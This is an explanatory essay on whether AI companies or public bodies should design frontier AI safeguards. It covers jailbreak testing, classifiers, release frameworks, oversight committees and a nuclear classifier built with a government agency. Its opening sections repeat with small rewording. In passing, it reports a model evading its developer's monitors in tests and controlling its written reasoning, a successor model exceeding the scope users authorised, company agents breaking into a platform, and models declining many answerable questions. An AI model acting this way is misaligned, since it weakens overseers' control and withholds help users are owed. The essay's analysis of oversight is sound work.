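# Who should design AI safety safeguards: private firms or public bodies?

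## The question, the parties and the kinds of expertise involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers are a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the models and design most of the safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some are technical, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, and some are organisational, such as a rule about when a company may release a model. Governments, academic researchers and specialist testing organisations also take part, and people disagree about how large their part should be. Much of that disagreement is about who has the expertise to design a safeguard and who has the expertise to tell whether it works.

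Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chairman, put the companies' case on the NBC programme *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* quotes him as preferring that "the current companies define reasonable boundaries" and adding, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." Schmidt had himself chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, as Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* notes. He wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom. Semafor pointed out that other industry leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI, took a different tone that month.

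A month earlier, Schmidt had made a milder claim. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a government response "today" would be clumsy because very few people in government understood the technology. A government can fix that shortage by hiring. But if nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible, as he said in May, hiring people from the industry helps only until their knowledge goes out of date.

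By December 2024 Schmidt sounded different again. In an ABC interview about AI systems that improve themselves, he said that government has a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions". Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports that he credited the idea to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state and Schmidt's co-author. Schmidt had not necessarily changed his mind. The two remarks may be about different things, which is easier to see after looking at what a safeguard consists of.

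### One dangerous request and the layers it meets

Suppose that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology asks a chatbot for help in producing a known pathogen.

Developers first train their models to refuse such requests, and the models usually do. But people write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round that training. For the equivalent problem in hacking, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Jailbreak tests are deliberately hard, so these figures are no guide to ordinary use, but they show why a developer would want safeguards in addition to training.

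A classifier, a separate model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, backs it up. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes classifiers that watch both the user's messages and the model's answers as they appear, and cut off the dangerous ones. Anthropic based their design on a guess that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on question after question without making the model less capable, and less about tricks that work only once. The company concedes that it can't be confident about this, since somebody might get a whole plan out of a single session.

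The next safeguard is checking accounts, because some people have good reasons to ask for material that classifiers block. Anthropic allows one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers after manual vetting. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions in large organisations to named individuals rather than to everyone. It also offers a version without required classifiers to users who hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances and work on the matching government networks, so the state does much of the vetting for that version. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk.

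OpenAI and Anthropic face much the same problem in monitoring for misuse, but their defences differ somewhat. When OpenAI's filters catch a suspicious biology request, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review, human reviewers step in where needed, and the user may lose the account, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. It also pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 of them take part in an average month. It has given less priority to checking conversations after the fact because it found the results too hard to act on, while OpenAI still counts such checks among its layers of defence.

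The last layer, the release rule, applied before our user typed anything. It sets out what has to be in place before a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model it must also do so during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, measured Astra against it and approved its own safeguards. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two days later, on launch day.

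### Four jobs

Safeguarding AI involves at least four jobs: deciding how much risk is acceptable, designing the safeguard, testing it, and enforcing its use, for example by holding back a release or closing an account. People who argue about "who should regulate AI" often treat these as one job, though one party need not do all four.

In a trial described in Anthropic's risk report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high, though every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic's threshold for requiring its stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

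People who know biology and testing are best placed to measure the 2.5, which has wide error bars. Choosing the 2.8 meant deciding how much extra help to a would-be poisoner is too much, and biology and computer science can inform that decision but not settle it. (Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them.) The same goes for the report's overall verdict that the remaining risk is "very low but not negligible", which may be right but is a company's judgement about a risk that falls mostly on people who aren't its customers.

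Schmidt trusted the companies because they understand what is possible, which is a reason to let them design safeguards. But he proposed letting them draw "reasonable boundaries", which sounds much more like deciding how much risk is acceptable. Their technical understanding doesn't justify that on its own. Kissinger's worry, as Schmidt reported it, was about who makes that decision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that companies that regulate themselves may respond to political pressure but by definition answer to no formal public oversight. It proposes a market of independent private regulators supervised by government, so its case against self-regulation is not an argument for having officials write the filters.

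### Four kinds of knowledge

"Expertise" also covers several things, and different people hold them.

A model's developer knows far more about it than any outsider does, because the developer has the training data, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the usage records and the engineers. But even the developer's knowledge is limited and may not be enough. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it sometimes evaded the company's monitors in tests where researchers told it to.

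Who knows most about the hazard varies by field. Governments hold most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons and keep it classified, and Anthropic says that it works with the US Department of Energy on this risk. In biology, Anthropic drew on Deloitte and on SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to work out how an attack might unfold. Specialists in biology disagree, for instance, over how much depends on tacit skill, the laboratory know-how that cannot be learned from text. Developers probably have the most direct knowledge of the hazard in cybersecurity. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws.

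Expertise in attack and testing belongs to people who break systems, whether professionally or as a hobby. Red-teaming, attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the skill of whoever does it. Developers employ red-teamers and also pay outsiders, Anthropic through its bounty programme and OpenAI through firms such as Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools.

The last kind of expertise is knowledge of what the public will accept. Developers know a good deal about what their customers want, but customers are only some of the people at risk. Legislatures, courts and regulators have slow and imperfect procedures for finding out what everyone else will accept, and they have the authority to act on what they learn. I don't think any amount of access to a model would provide this knowledge.

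## The question, the parties and the kinds of expertise involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models. These developers also design most of the safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards are technical, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, and others are organisational, such as a rule about when a company may release a model. Governments, academic researchers and specialist testing organisations also take part, and people disagree about how large their role should be. Much of that disagreement is about who has the expertise to design a safeguard and who has the expertise to tell whether it works.

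Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chairman, made the companies' case in May 2023 on the NBC programme *Meet the Press*. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, quotes him as preferring that "the current companies define reasonable boundaries", and adding that "There's no one in the government who could get it right." Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, notes that Schmidt had himself chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom, and not for each to do as it liked. Semafor pointed out that other industry leaders, naming Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI, took a different tone at the time.

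A month earlier, Schmidt had made a milder claim. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a government response "today" would be clumsy because very few people in government understood the technology. A government can fix that by hiring. But in May he said that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible. If he was right, hiring helps only while the recruits' knowledge of the industry is current.

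By December 2024 he sounded different again. In an ABC interview that touched on self-improving AI, he said that government has a role and that technologists "should not be the only ones making these decisions". Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*, reports that he credited the idea to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state and his co-author. Schmidt had not clearly changed his mind, since the two remarks may be about different things. Looking at what a safeguard consists of helps show why.

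### One dangerous request and the layers it meets

Suppose that someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology asks a chatbot for help in producing a known pathogen.

As a first safeguard, developers train their models to refuse such requests, and the models usually do. But people write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round that training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for the equivalent problem in hacking. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Jailbreak tests are deliberately hard, so these figures are no guide to ordinary use, but they do show why a developer would want another safeguard behind the training.

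One safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes classifiers that monitor both the user's messages and the model's answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Their design relies on a guess that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore worries most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on question after question without making the model's answers worse, and less about a trick that works once. The company concedes that it can't be confident about this, since somebody might get a whole plan out of a single session.

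Some people have good reasons to make requests that safeguards would block, so firms also check accounts. Anthropic lets one large life sciences company use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers after manual vetting, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions in large organisations to individuals rather than to everyone. It also offers a version without required classifiers to users who hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances and work on the matching government networks, so the state does much of the vetting for this group. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for accounts that it rates as higher risk, for which Astra refuses a wider range of requests.

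Developers also monitor for misuse, and OpenAI and Anthropic have built somewhat different defences against much the same problem. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, when its filters catch a suspicious biology request, the system blocks the answer and starts an automated review. Human reviewers step in where needed, and the user may lose their account. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. It also pays hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 of them are active in an average month. It has given less priority to checking conversations after the fact because it found the results too hard to act on, while OpenAI still counts such checks among its layers of defence.

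The last layer, a release rule, applied before the user typed anything. It sets what must be in place before a company releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for a "Critical" model it must also do so during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards the company needs. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model two days later. OpenAI had set the threshold, measured the model against it and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

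### Four jobs

Safeguarding AI involves at least four jobs: deciding how much risk is acceptable, designing the safeguard, testing it, and enforcing its use, for example by holding back a release or closing an account. People who argue about "who should regulate AI" often treat these as one job, but one party need not do all four.

A trial in Anthropic's risk report shows how close together they can be. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet or a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans. The group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the internet group's 25%, though every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic's threshold for requiring its stronger safeguards was 2.8 times.

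The 2.5 is a measurement with wide error bars, and people who know biology and testing are best placed to make it. Setting the 2.8 meant deciding how much extra help to a would-be attacker is too much, which biology and computer science can inform but not settle. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 anyway, because it could no longer rule out the need for them. The same goes for the report's overall conclusion that the remaining risk is "very low but not negligible". That conclusion may be right, but it is a company's judgement about a risk that falls mostly on people who aren't its customers.

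Schmidt trusted the companies because they understand what is possible, which is a reason to let them design safeguards. But he proposed letting them draw "reasonable boundaries", which sounds much more like deciding how much risk is acceptable, and technical understanding alone doesn't justify giving them that decision. Kissinger's worry, as Schmidt reported it, was about that decision. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that companies that regulate themselves may respond to political pressure but by definition answer to no formal public oversight. It proposes a market of independent private regulators under government supervision, so its criticism of self-regulation is not an argument for having officials write the filters.

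### Four kinds of knowledge

"Expertise" also covers several things, and different people hold them.

A model's developer knows far more about it than any outsider does, because the developer has the training data, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the usage records and the engineers. But this knowledge has limits and may not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, records that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it sometimes got past the company's monitors in tests where researchers pushed it to try.

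Who knows most about the hazard itself depends on the field. Governments hold most of the knowledge about nuclear weapons, much of it classified, and Anthropic says that it works with the US Department of Energy on this risk. In biology, Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to work out how an attack might happen. Specialists in the field disagree, for instance, over how much depends on tacit skill, the laboratory know-how that people can't learn from text. Developers probably have the most direct knowledge of the hazard in cybersecurity. During one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws.

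Expertise in attacking and testing systems belongs to people who do it professionally or as a hobby. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the skill of whoever does it. Developers do it in-house but also pay outsiders. Anthropic runs a bounty programme, and OpenAI hires firms such as Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools.

The last kind of expertise is knowledge of what the public will accept. Developers know a good deal about what their customers want, but customers are only some of the people at risk, and access to a model doesn't reveal what the others will accept. Legislatures, courts and regulators have slow and imperfect procedures for finding that out, and they have the authority to act on the answer.

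### The outside bodies, and how much they can see

On the public side, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models, sometimes before release. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, holds the American government's knowledge of nuclear weapons. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. There are also third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models or practices. METR, a non-profit, has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models.

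What any of them can find out depends on their access to the model. In the pathogen example, a tester with black-box access sees only the refusal and can't tell whether the model declined the request or a classifier blocked it. A tester with grey-box access also sees some internal information, perhaps the model's written reasoning and the classifier's logs, and can tell which safeguard worked. White-box access includes the model's weights and full workings, so the tester can remove the refusal training and check what knowledge the model contains. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A few collaborations with government institutes had involved deeper access.

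### The argument for company design

Written out, the case for leaving safeguards to the developers has four premises:

1. Developers know most about their models.
2. Nobody else can catch up in time.
3. Those who know most will use what they know for safety.
4. When they make mistakes, somebody will notice.

Schmidt asserted the first two. The others tend to go unstated, but the conclusion depends on them, because a company could know everything and still use that knowledge badly, or use it well but make a mistake and never discover it.

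It is hard to dispute that developers know the most about their own models, but good safeguards may also depend on knowledge of hazards or attacks that developers lack. Evidence of this would be outside testers finding serious weaknesses that the developer's own staff had missed, or a safeguard that the developer could not have built without somebody else's secret information.

Whether others can catch up "in time" depends on how quickly models advance. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and put Astra in the Critical class on 1 September, about seven months later. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments lack technical expertise, good information and speed, and that anyone who wants them in charge has to show they would do better than the companies, not just list the companies' faults. Brundage and colleagues agree that most governments struggle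 to build and keep the necessary staff. They favour private auditors under public oversight, though some of them work for organisations that assess developers and so have a stake in that conclusion. A public body that recruited capable people and produced useful tests within a model generation or two would count against the premise, as would outsiders who did the job without matching the developer's knowledge of the model.

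The knowledge gap also makes public design vulnerable to regulatory capture, the steering of public rules or regulators towards the interests of those they regulate. Capture need not involve bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a regulator finds it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than it does. If a ministry approves whatever developers explain to it, the developers are still designing the safeguards, even if the law gives that role to the ministry.

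There is some evidence that the companies use their knowledge for safety. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Evidence against this would be a company pressing its safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early, or weakening a published commitment when a rival pulled ahead. Schmidt himself has had doubts, and MIT Sloan reports that he asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. The pact he hopes for, to prevent a race to the bottom, makes sense only if some companies might otherwise join one.

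*Nirvana AI Governance* claims that self-regulation sometimes works, especially where ordinary users can see the service improve. Failures that users never see, or that stay hidden until an outsider happens to find them, would be a reason not to rely on self-regulation. A lack of known failures is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its dark-web searches had found no universal jailbreaks in private circulation, but that it could not easily tell whether there were none or whether the searchers had failed to get into the places where people would share them.

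## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will look for in its models and which safeguards it will require if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Because the companies wrote these documents themselves, the history of the documents is fairly direct evidence of what developers do with their knowledge when the decision is theirs.

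### OpenAI's framework, from test to release

OpenAI rated Astra under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI counts only risks of "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

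In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

OpenAI uses automated tests to judge whether a model is near a threshold, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that it is. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, since an attacker might get round the refusals, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders who recommend safeguards, then reviews the results. It may rely on its own judgement instead of the scores, and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or red-teaming by experts.

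If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could occur, match safeguards to each and estimate how much risk remains. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the framework explicitly allows leadership to act without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it.

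### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- giving people with an undergraduate-level technical background significant help with known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- having enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation to carry out serious sabotage;
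- automating research in fields such as AI itself.

For each threshold, the policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights against even well-resourced attackers, while its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on that kind of security.

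Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's safety policy, make the final decision on whether the report is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the danger anyway. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review.

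At both companies, the chief executive has the main say in ordinary decisions, and the people who can overrule those decisions sit on boards or a trust within the company's own structure. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for management to hide a finding.

### What developers can do that others can't

Astra's last weeks before release are good evidence for leaving safeguard design to the companies. OpenAI saw the danger first because it had the model. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still planning at that point to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release.

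Eleven days later, OpenAI described a new monitoring system in which classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators then review the model's reasoning and tool use. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this type on hold (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that teams could not proceed with their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new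 requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

A regulator with the legal power could have ordered this pause, but it would probably have found it much harder to identify which training runs to stop or to build a monitor for systems it had never used.

Outside research also struggles to keep up with new models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models raise biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its February rewrite, cites this as one reason it is so hard to show definitively that a model has passed a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic had already dropped the idea of having its board approve tests in advance, because the most accurate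 tests changed too often. If a company's own directors can't keep up, a ministry would probably do worse. But dropping board approval also took away one of the directors' checks on management, and it is not obvious that the added speed was worth it.

Anthropic also credits its policy with prompting it to build safeguards. It developed its classifiers for biological and chemical requests to meet a standard it had set itself, and some other companies have since added similar ones. That is an achievement for a voluntary document, though this is Anthropic's own account of its motives.

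### Decisions that changed

Rules that never cost a company anything would be weak evidence for self-regulation. OpenAI's record in 2026 includes some that did.

Work on Astra slowed in August because the model might receive a Critical rating. When OpenAI gave it that rating in September, the company also restricted what customers received. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

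OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This is probably better evidence than the Astra case, because OpenAI gave up a launch and not just some features. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, employee use and public release. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed before public release, which is when one would want a model to fail. Still, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the resulting scrutiny might have led the company to hold the model back even without a framework.

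The Safety and Security Committee has used its powers too. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, welcomes this but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the committee caught a problem that management had missed or just asked for more time to complete paperwork.

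The committee may be OpenAI's most important internal check, and it also owes some of its strength to state officials, who don't design classifiers themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept 20 concessions. One lets the committee, which belongs to the non-profit that oversees the company, require safety measures and halt releases. Another requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety.

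It is unclear how well the committee oversees the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff to help them. As of September, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board.

### The author of a rule can rewrite it

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that if a model reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the company would halt further development until it had specified safeguards of a matching standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it while the old framework was still in place.

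OpenAI can reply that it did specify safeguards, since it published them with the Critical rating on 1 September. But because it published both on the same day, it never officially had a Critical model without a standard for it, so the promise to halt never came into force. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising its protections when it needed them instead of taking them from a standard written beforehand. The criticism is fair even if the protections were good, because a company writes such rules in advance so that it chooses the standard before it knows how burdensome it will be.

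The same group found a gap between OpenAI's voluntary promises and its enforceable ones. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice. California can penalize OpenAI under its law for breaching this framework. Not For Private Gain reads it as leaving out the promise to halt development at the Critical level and mostly covering models released to the public, while the voluntary framework also covers models used inside the company. If that reading is right, OpenAI has kept some of its strongest commitments in the document it can change most freely.

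Anthropic's best-known revision to its framework concerns pausing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used "AI Safety Levels", numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If Anthropic found that a model in training had become as capable as one that needed level 3 security, and that security was not yet ready, it promised to pause training until it was. For models it had already released, it promised to put equivalent temporary measures in place or, failing that, to withdraw the model.

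Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Since version 3.0 of February 2026, Anthropic's duty to delay has depended on what its competitors are doing. The duty applies to "highly capable" models, those that cross the automated-research threshold. Under the current text, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

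Neither duty covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, the case that worries many people most. In such a race, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In 2025 it had to stop unless it invoked the footnote. Now it may continue unless it judges that it is clearly ahead or that all its serious rivals are careful.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

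1. The thresholds turned out to be vaguer than expected. Models came near them, and nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed.
2. Governments moved slowly, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. The safeguards for higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

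The underlying argument is that if a careful company stops development while its competitors continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research on the best models.

Reactions to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were mixed. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the Effective Altruism Forum on the day of the change, expected people to be upset about losing "hard commitments" but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It added that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

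GovAI is probably right about honesty. If a company would drop a promise under pressure, outsiders are better off knowing that than being falsely reassured. But anyone who defends Anthropic by saying it could always revise the policy concedes the critics' main point. If the old commitment held only as long as Anthropic wanted it to, it was a statement of intentions, which is not enough to show that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves.

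Smaller revisions raise a milder form of the same problem. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and its new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first activated its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that level 3 security had to withstand. Between April and July 2026, it revised the automated-research threshold twice and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once.

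Anthropic published each change with an explanation, and some of the explanations are good, such as that testing every three months makes teams rush. Without the company's disclosure, outsiders might never have learned about the missed deadline. But management proposed the changes and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust, and outsiders could read the list afterwards.

### Companies checking one another

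Both frameworks now contain clauses that a company can apply only if it knows what its rivals are doing. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic's duty to delay depends on similar knowledge, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to apply it.

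Some of that information passes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Anthropic used discussions there to help choose which capabilities to track. It also planned to share with the Forum, and with government institutes, a confidential list of the weapons-related capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Sharing like this helps participants agree on what to look for, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a competitor has skimped on safety, since members have little reason to disclose their own lapses.

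In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's publicly available models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which avoided some false answers but also withheld many true ones.

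Rivals may be the best-qualified testers outside the developer itself, and here they reported weaknesses in each other's products. But the models were already on the market, so no release depended on the results, and either company could have declined to take part. Competitors also have mixed motives, since they gain from embarrassing each other but risk criticism in return.

Anthropic itself doesn't think that frameworks companies write for themselves are enough. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is adequate. This follows from its reasons for dropping the pause commitment, because if competition prevents a careful company from binding itself, someone else has to bind all the companies at once.

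The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does so only in a weak sense. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, and other outlets reported that its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of what he called a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo (2026) reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*.

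OpenAI already had a board safety committee when it signed the accord. Anthropic had already promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it follows its own procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An auditor under the accord would add little by checking the same thing, but much more if it could tell a company that its safeguards are too weak, though the company could still legally ignore the advice.

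## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The classifier flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

An AI developer is less able to learn about the hazard on its own in the nuclear field than in any other. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that paid physicists to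 write realistic examples of dangerous answers might run into the same law. It can hire consultants to tell it what is dangerous in biology, but it more or less has to ask the government about nuclear weapons.

### How the two sides built it

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, where they could ask questions that would reveal secrets if typed into an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such a setting, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The company did not disclose what the testers found.

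After about a year, the NNSA drew on the red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. This was probably the most important step, because Anthropic could use the list without the agency revealing the underlying secrets. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.

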